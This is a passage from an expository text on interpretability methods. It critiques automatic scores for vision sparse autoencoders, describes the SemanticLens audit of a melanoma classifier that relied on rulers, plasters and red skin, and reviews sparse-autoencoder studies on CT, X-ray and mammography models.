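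Colin, Oliver and Serre argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (2026) that experiments should test the independent evaluators on whom certification depends, rather than experts confirming what they already expect. For the pneumonia network, these evaluators could be radiologists who had no part in building it. Some would predict the network's answers on new X-rays with the help of the separated units and others without, and the difference in their accuracy would measure how much the units helped.

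## Automatic interpretability scores tested against people

Experiments with people are slow, so most papers on splitting neurons report automatic scores instead. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) applies seven such scores to the same vision SAEs to check whether they agree. One score imitates a person trying to work out what a feature responds to, and the paper compares it with real people's answers.

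### The Autointerpretability Score for images

Automatic interpretability scoring comes from work on language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used one model to generate a possible explanation of what a neuron responds to, and a second model to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. They scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations, and most scored poorly.

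Chiaburu and colleagues' version for images, the Autointerpretability Score (AIS), has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations for image patches.
2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares.
3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Show a language model the captions for five of them, with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the active squares have in common.
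4. Give the model its own answer and the captions for the other five images, mixed with five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The language models came from Google's Gemma family. With four squares instead of 160 and invented numbers, the last two steps might look like this:

| Caption | Real activation | Predicted from "green plants" | Predicted from "birds" |
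|---|---|---|---|
| Curled green leaf | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Short grass | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Brown wing feathers | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Calm blue water | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The real activations average 4 and differ from that average by 4, 2, −2 and −4. The predictions from "green plants" differ from their own average by 4, 4, −4 and −4. The products of the paired differences add up to 48. The squared differences add up to 40 for the real activations and 64 for the predictions, so the AIS is 48/√(40 × 64), or 0.95. The wrong explanation, "birds", gets −0.54.

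An incomplete explanation can still score highly. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma's explanation was that a feature responds to green vegetation, and the feature's AIS was 0.76. But one of the squares given to Gemma showed blue sky and clouds and had an activation of 6, while a square of grass had only 5. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a related weakness in this kind of score for text. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", the broader explanation "stop" can still score highly.

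### Sixteen people and two features

To check the AIS against people, Chiaburu and colleagues ran an online survey about two SAE features, one for tree branches and one for water. Both came from an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations for bird photographs. Participants saw five images with each square's activation marked low, medium or high, and described the concept. They then predicted the activations in ten new images. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which left 16 for the analysis.

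Gemma's predictions had an AIS of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, compared with averages of 0.51 and 0.63 for the participants. The researchers also scored each image separately. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They left out six images in which the feature was inactive everywhere, because a correlation is undefined when all the real values are the same.

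This suggests that Gemma and people find the same images easy, but it does not show that the AIS can tell clear features from unclear ones, because the survey covered only two features and most participants could name both. Testing that would require dozens of features with high, middling and low scores. Excluding participants who gave vague descriptions also removed some of the evidence that the features were hard to name. Because Gemma did better than the average participant, a high AIS may overstate how well people would understand a feature.

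*C2R* (2026) covered more features in a comparison for language models. Three annotators repeated the automatic procedure for 30 SAE features. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the automatic scores.

### Seven scores for 27 autoencoders

For the main comparison, Chiaburu and colleagues used three sets of photographs: CUB-200-2011 (birds), a 100-class part of ImageNet, and Caltech 101 (objects). They passed these through DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT), and trained three types of SAE on the activations. These were a "vanilla" SAE with a sparsity penalty, a TopK SAE and a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks one feature at a time to explain whatever the previous ones left over. Each had 12,288 features. Besides the AIS, the comparison included R² for reconstruction, the Monosemanticity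 Score and four scores that describe the SAE's features and their directions:

- Sparsity: the share of feature activations that are not zero, so a higher value means a less sparse SAE.
- OOD (out-of-distribution) score: how far the features' directions are, on average, from the nearest real activation.
- Coherence: the cosine similarity of the two most similar directions, ignoring the sign.
- Connectivity: the share of feature pairs that are active together in at least one image.

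Averaging the paper's results over the nine combinations of network and dataset gives:

| Score | Vanilla | TopK | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Active features | 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| OOD score | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Connectivity | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Monosemanticity Score | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| AIS | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

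The two scores meant as direct measures of interpretability disagree. Matching Pursuit SAEs rank last on the Monosemanticity Score but first on the AIS. Across all 27 SAEs, the correlation between the two scores is −0.33, recalculated from the paper's table. The AIS is also nearly unrelated to the share of active features (−0.18) and to R² (0.22). Chiaburu and colleagues describe a trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability, but the correlation with R² suggests, if anything, that better reconstruction goes with a higher AIS.

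Only three pairs of scores had correlations beyond ±0.6, which the researchers counted as high. The share of active features had a correlation of 0.79 with the OOD score and −0.91 with coherence, and the correlation between the OOD score and coherence was −0.86. The −0.91 surprised the researchers because it means sparser SAEs had more similar feature directions, whereas under the theory behind SAEs, sparse features should have directions nearly at right angles.

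### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The linear representation hypothesis, in the form Chiaburu and colleagues use, holds that a network's activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each of which stands for a concept people can understand. They divide it into three measurable conditions: more features than neurons, nearly perpendicular directions, and few active features per input. They argue that these conditions may be necessary for features to be understandable but are not sufficient, because none of them refers to people. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could meet all three and still have features that nobody can name.

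The argument is sound, but the experiment does not test it, because none of the 27 SAEs meets all three conditions. The vanilla SAEs have fairly distinct directions, but half their features are active at once. The Matching Pursuit SAEs are sparse but contain nearly identical directions. The TopK SAEs keep about 2,460 features active per patch, although the networks have only 384 or 768 outputs to explain.

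An untrained TopK SAE is a better counterexample. With enough features, it meets all three conditions automatically, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. But when Klotz and colleagues tested one, its features matched human-labelled concepts much less well than those of trained SAEs. An untrained SAE also reconstructs the activations poorly, but adding good reconstruction as a fourth condition would not be enough, because the "cat with car" feature from the earlier example would meet it while mixing two concepts.

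The conditions may not even be necessary for readable features. Directions for two breeds of terrier would probably be similar, yet a person could name both. In Fel and colleagues' test, the relaxed Archetypal SAE recovered known objects better than a TopK SAE, although its directions resemble one another more. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) cautions more generally that many everyday categories have no known set of necessary and sufficient conditions, so it proposes measuring people's judgements instead.

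Chiaburu and colleagues say they challenged the hypothesis itself. But poor scores for an SAE could also mean that the network has readable directions and the SAE failed to find them.

### Different properties or faulty measurements

Scores can disagree because they measure different things or because they measure the same thing badly. Random error limits how strongly two scores can correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

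Reliability is the share of a score's variation that comes from lasting differences between features. If two scores measured exactly the same property with reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their correlation would be only about 0.4.

The text version of the AIS can be far less reliable than that. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features of two language models repeatedly, drawing new example texts each time. The estimated reliability was about zero for both models. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten in the next, although the averages over all features changed little. No one has published the same test for images, where Chiaburu and colleagues score each feature on only ten images.

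This kind of error probably doesn't explain the low correlations among the 27 SAEs, because each AIS in that comparison is an average over about 200 features. If single features differ by about 0.3, the random error of such an average is about 0.02, which is small compared with the range of the averages (0.02 to 0.43). Systematic errors are a more likely cause, because averaging doesn't remove them.

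The Monosemanticity Score has been written with two different formulas. The version explained earlier divides the weighted similarities by the total weight, while Chiaburu and colleagues divide them by the number of image pairs. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also prints this second formula, but its results probably come from the first, because its best scores of 1.00 would be practically impossible for sparse features under the second. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a feature that is active on few images a score near zero, however alike those images are. In the earlier example, the sparse parrot feature would drop from 0.80 to 0.07, below the 0.13 of the parrot neuron with weak responses.

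Chiaburu and colleagues' version of the Monosemanticity Score may largely measure how often a feature is active. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the less sparse the SAE, the higher it scored. DINOv2's own neurons, which are active on most images, also scored higher than a vanilla SAE's features (0.060 to 0.050), but they scored lower on the AIS (0.28 to 0.35). The researchers present this as further evidence that the two scores disagree.

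The vanilla SAEs had a coherence of 0.2111 on all three datasets for both SigLIP and ViT, and 0.3146 on all three for DINOv2, even though each SAE learned from different activations. These values are close to what 12,288 random directions would give, about 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. They most likely come from a shared random initialization that training hardly changed. If so, the surprising −0.91 mostly compares random directions with learned ones. Coherence also depends on a single pair of features, so one duplicate among 12,288 would raise it to 1.

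Connectivity was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it could hardly have correlated with other measures. Chiaburu and colleagues read these values as a first sign that the features remain polysemantic, but two single-concept features, such as one for dogs and one for grass, can both be active in the same photograph.

The captions and the language model both introduce errors into the AIS. Shuffling the captions lowered the average AIS from 0.35 to −0.01, so they do carry relevant information. But LLaVA describes each square alone, while a vision transformer uses the rest of the image when it processes each patch, which could explain why the vegetation feature was active on a patch of sky. A fixed grid can also cut an object into unrecognisable pieces. For one SAE, the average AIS ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which of six Gemma models was used. A low AIS can therefore mean that the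 feature is unclear, that LLaVA left out the relevant detail or that Gemma's reasoning was poor.

### Claims of monosemanticity without people

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single automatic score is enough to verify that a vision SAE is interpretable. Because several of the scores have problems, the paper's correlations support this conclusion less firmly than it suggests. But those problems are also a reason not to rely on one score, since changing a denominator can reverse a ranking. A paper that reports only a higher Monosemanticity Score or C-Score has shown that another network represents the images that activate its units as more similar, but not that people can name the units or that the names predict when the units are active.

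Researchers can still trust automatic scores if they check them against enough human data. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced a score for single units in vision networks that correlates well with people's results in earlier experiments. They also confirmed the score's predictions in a new experiment with people, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. This evidence is much stronger than a survey about two features, but it applies only to the kind of task and images they tested.

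Testing a score on features that should score poorly is cheaper than recruiting people. Klotz and colleagues calculated several scores for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The average Monosemanticity Score hardly differed between the three. Their own two scores, which use human-labelled concepts, clearly separated the trained SAEs from the rest. A score that fails this test can't be used to show that training made the features more interpretable, but passing doesn't guarantee that a score will agree with people.

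For the pneumonia network, the AIS could favour the wrong features. LLaVA would probably mention printed letters in a square of an X-ray but might describe both a hazy shadow and healthy tissue as "smooth grey texture". The lettering feature would get a high score and the shadow feature a low one, even if a radiologist could recognise both. The reviewer could check this by having radiologists caption a sample of films and comparing the scores from their captions with those from LLaVA's.

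## SemanticLens: auditing a melanoma classifier

The pneumonia network is invented, but researchers have audited a real medical classifier neuron by neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a way to find out what each neuron in a network responds to. One of its tests is on a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. The first author, Maximilian Dreyer, also led the work on PURE. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, and the figures here are from the January 2025 preprint.

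SemanticLens measures how polysemantic neurons are but doesn't split them, so the melanoma audit shows what an auditor can do with whole neurons.

### Searching for neurons with words

SemanticLens describes a neuron by the images that activate it most. For ImageNet networks, it takes 30 images per neuron and crops each to the part that drove the activation. A foundation model such as CLIP turns the crops into embeddings, and the average embedding represents the neuron. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds, which differ from crop to crop.

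Because CLIP embeds text as well as images, a user can type a phrase and look for the neurons closest to it. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, a summary from the institute that developed the method, gives the example of asking whether a network knows that a blue-whitish veil is associated with melanoma. The score for a match is

alignment = similarity of neuron and phrase − similarity of neuron and empty phrase

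SemanticLens calculates a neuron's alignment with a concept by taking its cosine similarity to a caption naming the concept and subtracting its cosine similarity to the unfilled caption template, such as "an image of". For example, if a neuron's similarity is 0.28 to "an image of a ruler" and 0.22 to "an image of", its alignment with "ruler" is 0.06. SemanticLens labels each neuron with the best-aligned concept from a list, or leaves it unlabelled if no alignment reaches a threshold. It places neurons from different networks in the same embedding space, so users can also compare what two networks have learned.

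The reviewer of the pneumonia network could search for "lettering" in this way if she had a foundation model that works well on X-rays.

The user writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, cues that often accompany the right answer in the data but have no real connection with it. SemanticLens records how strongly each neuron aligns with its closest match on each list. It also estimates how much the neuron contributed to the network's answers, using concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of the LRP method on which PURE's contribution vectors are based. A neuron that matches a spurious concept and contributes strongly is a warning sign. If a neuron matches neither list, someone has to look at its images.

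Dreyer and colleagues first tried this on a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's "ox" class. To recognize oxen, the network used curved horns and short, rough fur, but also carts, palm trees and Indian people, because many of the photographs show farmers at work. To test whether the last three cues mattered, the researchers generated pictures that contained all of them but no ox. The network placed "ox" among its five most likely classes for more than half of these pictures. The researchers then examined 26 other classes and found that the network used spurious or background cues for every one, such as snow for "shovel".

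### Clarity and polysemanticity

SemanticLens has two scores for how easy a neuron is to understand. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the neuron's crops. For polysemanticity, the method sorts the crops into two clusters and adds up the embeddings in each:

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sums

Clarity alone can't distinguish a neuron with two clear meanings from one with a single vague theme. For example, a neuron might have four crops, two of rulers and two of dark lesions, with a similarity of 0.9 between crops of the same kind and 0.15 between crops of different kinds. Its clarity is the average over the six pairs, 0.4, and its polysemanticity is 0.84. A second neuron might have four loosely related crops with a similarity of 0.4 for every pair. Its clarity is also 0.4, but its polysemanticity is only 0.43. The gap in polysemanticity would be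 wider with more crops.

The researchers checked both scores against the judgements of people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In the polysemanticity study, participants looked at a neuron's top 20 crops and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. One theme counted as monosemantic, two or more as polysemantic, and none as halfway between. In the clarity study, participants rated how easily they could see the common theme in a set of ten crops, and chose the clearer of two sets. In both studies, the computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. The polysemanticity score matched those judgements better than clarity did, so the difference in the example matters in practice.

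This is much better evidence than the two-feature survey Chiaburu and colleagues used to check the AIS, but it has two limits. First, across three studies, including one on how similar two neurons are, the researchers collected 306 sets of answers and kept 218, mostly by removing participants who did poorly on questions with a known answer, so the correlations describe attentive participants. Second, the crops came from ImageNet, and the researchers did not repeat the check with skin lesions or dermatologists.

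### The ABCDE rule as a checklist

The audited network is a VGG-16 that separates melanomas from all other skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues trained and tested it with data from the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin).

The melanoma classifier was trained with a penalty on large activations to encourage sparse activity. In separate experiments on a small part of ImageNet, a much stronger version of this penalty made neurons clearer in all four networks tested. It also noticeably reduced polysemanticity in two of them, but hardly changed it in the other two. The melanoma classifier may therefore have been slightly easier to audit than one trained without the penalty.

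For the valid concepts, the researchers turned to the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanomas. They translated each letter into phrases:

| Letter | Meaning | Some of the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion, irregular pigment network |
| B | Border | ragged border, ill-defined border |
| C | Colour | blue-white veil, shades of brown |
| D | Diameter | large lesion, larger than 6mm |
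| E | Evolving | crusty surface, bleeding, growing |

The researchers also listed signs of benign lesions and other skin diseases, such as a regular border. Their list of spurious features included hairs, plasters, rulers, reddened skin, pen marks and dark image corners. To match the phrases to neurons, they used 20 image crops per neuron and WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on images of skin lesions.

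Diameter (D) and evolution (E) are difficult to judge from a single photograph. Diameter requires a scale, and one image cannot show that a lesion is growing. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists examined 100 images of melanomas but graded only asymmetry, border and colour. They left out diameter because most of the images had no scale. A neuron that matches "large lesion" may therefore respond to lesions that fill the frame, which depends partly on how close the camera was.

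The lists also overlap. For example, "crystalline structures" appears among both the colour signs of melanoma and the signs of other diseases. A neuron with this label could be evidence for melanoma or for another disease, so the label alone doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron correctly.

### Rulers, plasters and red skin

The audit covered the 512 neurons in the network's penultimate layer. Some matched signs that dermatologists use, including a blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for benign lesions. Others matched spurious concepts:

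- neuron 272: red skin
- neuron 403: measuring scales
- neuron 508: blue plasters

The relevance scores showed that the network used these cues. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

The data suggest a reason for the first two. None of the test images with red skin or a plaster showed a melanoma, so a network that treats either as a sign of a harmless lesion will usually be right on this dataset. Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues note in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* that several authors have claimed the ISIC data contain strong biases. In a clinic, the same shortcut could lead the network to miss a melanoma on red skin, and the test images could not reveal this error because they included no such case.

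Nobody had to inspect all 512 neurons for the audit, but someone had to list spurious concepts, such as plasters and rulers, in advance. Dreyer and colleagues took theirs from earlier publications about skin-lesion images. With a less familiar kind of image, more of the spurious neurons would probably go unlabelled. The foundation model, WhyLesionCLIP, can also introduce errors. If it had learned to associate rulers with melanoma, it might match a ruler neuron to a phrase about melanoma, and the audit would then count that neuron as valid.

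### Pruning and retraining

The researchers tried two ways to stop the network from using the spurious cues. First, they pruned 40 of its 512 neurons and left the rest of the network unchanged. Second, they retrained the network on different data. They looked at the images that most activated the spurious neurons and removed images with artefacts such as plasters and rulers from the training set. During training, they pasted hand-made artefacts onto random images so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

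Both methods raised accuracy on test images without artefacts. The gain was largest for melanomas, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. If a fifth of the 2,533 images in the whole test set were melanomas, this would mean at most about seven more classified correctly. The preprint gives no confidence interval for the gain, and the network still missed more than a quarter of the melanomas.

A second test measured how much the artefacts still affected the network. The researchers cut rulers and plasters out of real test images and pasted them onto clean ones. To imitate red skin, they mixed 30% of a reddish colour into every pixel. Pruning reduced the network's sensitivity to these changes only slightly. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanomas still fell by more than 20%. Retraining greatly reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts.

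The result for the red tint is odd because, according to the relevance scores, red skin counted towards "other", so adding red to a non-melanoma should have made the correct answer more likely. Dreyer and colleagues do not discuss this. One possible explanation is that the tint also changes the colour of the lesion, a valid cue for melanoma. If so, the test measures more than the network's use of red skin, and removing the red-skin neurons would not be expected to solve the problem.

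Pruning may have failed for rulers and plasters because other neurons carry the same information. In the ox example, a single ResNet-50 neuron accounted for up to 60.8% of the relevance for a prediction, compared with at most 8.0% in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. If the melanoma network, also a VGG-16, spreads relevance as widely, many neurons may respond weakly to rulers without having rulers among their top 20 images. The labels would miss these neurons, even though Oikarinen and Weng found that weak responses can add up to most of a neuron's effect.

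The audit was therefore most useful for finding the cues and the images that contained them. Removing the labelled neurons did little, but retraining improved robustness. The network was retrained on pasted artefacts and tested on artefacts of the same kinds, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a kind that nobody had listed.

### When one label covers two meanings

Polysemantic neurons make such an audit less reliable because SemanticLens represents each neuron by the average embedding of its image crops. Suppose 14 of a neuron's 20 crops show ragged borders and 6 show rulers. If the embeddings of the two kinds of crop are at right angles, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with a typical ragged border and 0.39 with a typical ruler. The neuron gets the label "ragged border", which is on the valid list.

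An attentive user might still notice the ruler, because the audit also records the best match on the spurious list. But if only one of the 20 crops showed a ruler, the similarity would fall to 0.05 and be hard to tell from noise, even though the neuron could respond moderately to rulers in hundreds of other images.

If the two meanings are more evenly balanced, the average may match no phrase well. Dreyer and colleagues found this in the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, where several polysemantic neurons lowered the network's alignment with the valid concepts. The auditor can at least see such neurons, but has to inspect them by hand.

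The preprint links neuron 179 in a late layer of the ResNet-50 first to long-furred animals on green grass and later to Indian people. One of the neuron numbers may be a misprint. But if the neuron does respond to both, an auditor who had read only the first description would have approved a neuron that also responds to a spurious cue.

Pruning a polysemantic neuron removes all its meanings. The melanoma audit gives no example of this, but it could happen with concepts the audit lists. A neuron might respond both to "red skin", which is a spurious concept, and to red or maroon lacunae (small coloured areas within a lesion), which are among the signs of non-melanoma lesions. Pruning the neuron because of the first would also remove valid evidence for the answer "other". Accuracy on clean images rose after pruning, so pruning did no harm on average, but the network could still have become worse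 at recognising a rare type of lesion, because all types except melanoma were combined into one class.

Auditors could use the polysemanticity score to identify such neurons before pruning. The account of the melanoma audit does not mention this use and gives no scores for the 40 pruned neurons.

Another option is to split the neurons first. Dreyer and colleagues write that SemanticLens can also work with SAE features or other learned directions, and they suggest such methods for networks whose neurons are hard to describe. PURE's virtual neurons could separate the crops of rulers from those of ragged borders, giving each group its own label, but pruning would require real subunits or SAE features. The researchers tried neither on the melanoma network, so it is not known whether splitting would have made pruning more effective.

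### Studies with dermatologists

The SemanticLens audit is for people who build or check a network. Other researchers have tested whether concept-based explanations help dermatologists diagnose melanoma, but those explanations did not come from split neurons.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that tells melanomas from ordinary moles (nevi) and explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. It gives a separate score for each characteristic of a lesion, so its developers chose the concepts in advance, whereas methods such as PURE and DUNE look for concepts inside an existing network.

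AI tools for diagnosing skin cancer are less often explained through concepts than through images. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers that used explainable AI in such tools. The explanations were images, such as heatmaps, in 17 of them and text with concepts familiar to dermatologists in 8.

The 2024 study had three phases and 116 participating clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Chanda and colleagues measured three outcomes and compared the explained diagnoses with those of a conventional AI system:

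- Confidence: the dermatologists were significantly more confident in their own diagnoses.
- Trust: they also trusted the system significantly more.
- Accuracy: the abstract reports no gain over conventional AI.

The system's explanations also agreed closely with the dermatologists' own. But more confidence and trust benefit patients only if the diagnoses are right. If confidence and trust rise while accuracy stays the same, dermatologists may become more willing to accept the system's mistakes.

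A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In this eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with standard AI. The difference was statistically significant but small. If the set contained equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, it amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With only 16 images, the result may depend on which lesions the researchers chose.

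Eye tracking showed that dermatologists fixated on more points when a lesion was complex or when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as a higher mental load. In difficult cases, this load was lower with explanations than with standard AI, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) statement *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*. The researchers plan further studies of workload and diagnostic quality in everyday clinical practice.

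If an explanation lists only lesion characteristics, a dermatologist can't tell from it whether the network used something outside the lesion. For example, a ruler in the image might raise the score for an irregular border, and the dermatologist would then see a plausible but false reason for the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues tested how sensitive their system was to such artefacts by superimposing two common rulers on every test image and measuring how much the output scores changed. A dermatologist who sees only one patient's image and its explanation can't practically run this check, so the developers or an independent auditor have to do it before the system is used.

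## Sparse autoencoders on medical images and other safety-critical data

Researchers have trained SAEs on the activations of networks that process body scans, chest X-rays and mammograms, whereas the melanoma audit labelled whole neurons. The SAE features carry a lot of medical information, but there is much less evidence that they are named correctly or that the networks rely on them.

### CT and MRI slices

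Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on two foundation models, BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, which was trained on general images. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans from ten institutions, and kept the scans from three of those institutions for testing. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

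All of these were Matryoshka SAEs with four nested groups of features. In the largest version, the groups contained the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192 features. The researchers tried 32 designs for each network, varying the number of features and how many could be active at once.

| Result | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the reconstruction, all designs | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
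| AUC from the original activations | 0.907 | 0.912 | – |
| AUC from SAE features | 0.82 (best design) | 0.85 (best design) | 0.61–0.65 |
| Share of original AUC from ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% | – |
| Share of retrieval quality from five features | 97.7% | 92.8% | – |
| Monosemanticity, all designs | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Feature names ranked first by the judge | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | – |

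The best SAE for BiomedParse reproduced 94.1% of the variation in the model's activations (an R² of 0.941). But an SAE also reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in the random network's activations, and the features from that network were of little use for recognising anatomy. A high R² therefore shows that an SAE reproduces the activations well, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

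AUC, another name for AUROC, here measures how well a classifier separates images with a given property, such as a visible liver, from images without it. With ten features, the classifier kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's original AUC, scoring about 0.80 instead of 0.907. Random guessing scores 0.5, which is already 55% of the original AUC. The ten features kept about 73% of the improvement over guessing for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

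The retrieval test used each image's five most active features to find similar images. Wesp and colleagues measured how similar the retrieved images were to the query in the original activations. For BiomedParse, the average similarity was 0.954, compared with 0.976 for a search with the full activations. Searching with a single feature already gave 0.93, so BiomedParse may place most scans close together. The paper doesn't give the similarity of two randomly chosen scans, which would show how hard the task was.

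The monosemanticity score uses the ten images that most activate a feature:

monosemanticity = coherence × specificity

Coherence is the average overlap between the images' lists of visible organs. Specificity is 1 − *H*/log 121, where *H* is the entropy of the organ counts (a measure of how widely they spread) and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten images show only the liver and spleen, coherence is 1 and specificity is 0.86. If all ten show the same 20 organs, coherence is still 1 but specificity drops to 0.38. A feature that reliably identifies one level of the abdomen can therefore score poorly. The score also doesn't measure whether a feature detects a tumour, because it uses only organ labels.

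MedGemma 27B, Google's medical image-and-text model, described the 100 highest-scoring features of each network. It based each description on five strongly activating images and details such as scan type and patient demographics. In a separate run, the model received the same images with five descriptions, four of them written for other features, and ranked the descriptions by fit. It ranked the correct description first for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with an expected 20 for each network from random guessing.

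This is a fairly easy test. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so "axial CT of the liver" might compete with a description of a knee MRI. The judge also saw the same images used to write the name, so the test doesn't measure whether the name predicts the feature's response to new scans. And if MedGemma misreads a structure, it will probably do so in both runs.

In one example, a language model chose features to match a request for abdominal CT slices of an elderly patient. DINOv3's features retrieved images of the abdomen, while BiomedParse's retrieved images of the chest. Neither set reliably captured the patient's age. The data contain only normal anatomy, so the study doesn't show whether SAE features for disease are equally clear.

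### Automatic names for chest X-ray features

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) worked with X-rays that show disease. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays and their reports. The SAE reproduced 98% of the variation in MedCLIP's activations, although 30% of its features were never active.

A smaller MedGemma model named each feature from 15 images that activated it most and 15 that activated it moderately. The same model then received the name with 30 activating and 30 non-activating images, and had to pick out those that matched. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The researchers list 21 distinct names with accuracies from 70% to 82%, including these, slightly shortened:

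| Feature | Name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1215 | Severe pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) with air trapping | 82% |
| 2320 | Right-sided pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 75% |
| 283 | Severe right-sided pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with multiple lines or tubes | 73% |
| 1251 | Cardiac device and associated pulmonary oedema | 72% |

Only two of MedCLIP's own neurons performed as well. But MedCLIP's layer has 512 neurons, while the SAE has about 5,700 active features, so the successful share is roughly 0.4% for both. The SAE's share may be higher because the researchers removed duplicate names. If they tested every active feature, guessing alone would produce about eight results of 70% or more. But accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names between features, so some of the names do carry information.

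A second measure, the entropy of each unit's correlations with the labelled findings, also improved only slightly. Its average fell from 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's neurons to 2.25 bits for the SAE features, which is equivalent to a unit correlating equally with 4.8 findings instead of 5.2.

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, had already used SAE features to write radiology reports. Their system, SAE-Rad, has 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on a typical X-ray. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each feature using radiologists' reports on the ten X-rays that activated it most. For a new X-ray, Claude turned the names of the active features into a report, so a wrong name would go directly into the patient's report.

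SAE-Rad scored 34.3 out of 100 on a measure of how well reports identify 14 common findings. CheXagent, a model trained on over a million X-rays, scored 22.5, and the more heavily trained MAIRA-2 scored 41.6. These scores suggest that many of the feature names are at least roughly right, but they don't show which ones.

### Changing the features

Abdulaal and colleagues tested two features, one for pacemakers and one for enlarged hearts. They trained an image generator to reconstruct X-rays from the network's activations, then raised a feature's value or removed the feature and looked at the new image. A pacemaker appeared or disappeared as expected. This is good evidence about what those two features represent, but not about how a diagnostic network would use them. They did not test the other features this way.

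In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) measured how keeping or removing SAE features affected a diagnostic prediction. The network, Mammo-CLIP, was trained on mammograms and their reports, and the task was to detect masses or suspicious calcifications. Nakka ranked 16,384 features by their average activation on images with and without each finding. Keeping only the ten highest-ranked features for each group nearly restored the original AUC in several cases. Removing more than ten top-ranked features lowered it sharply.

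So the prediction depends on a small group of features. But Nakka selected them by how active they were, and removing the most active features would disturb the network even if they had nothing to do with cancer. Removing equally active features with no link to the finding would be a useful control.

Nakka did not name the features automatically, but compared where they were active with regions marked in the dataset. In the fine-tuned network, the average precision of the top ten features ranged from 0.005 to 0.278 for calcifications and from 0 to 0.316 for masses, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nakka writes that the mass features matched less well, but their average in the table is higher (0.17 compared with 0.11). Either way, many of the features that the prediction seems to depend on locate the abnormality poorly.

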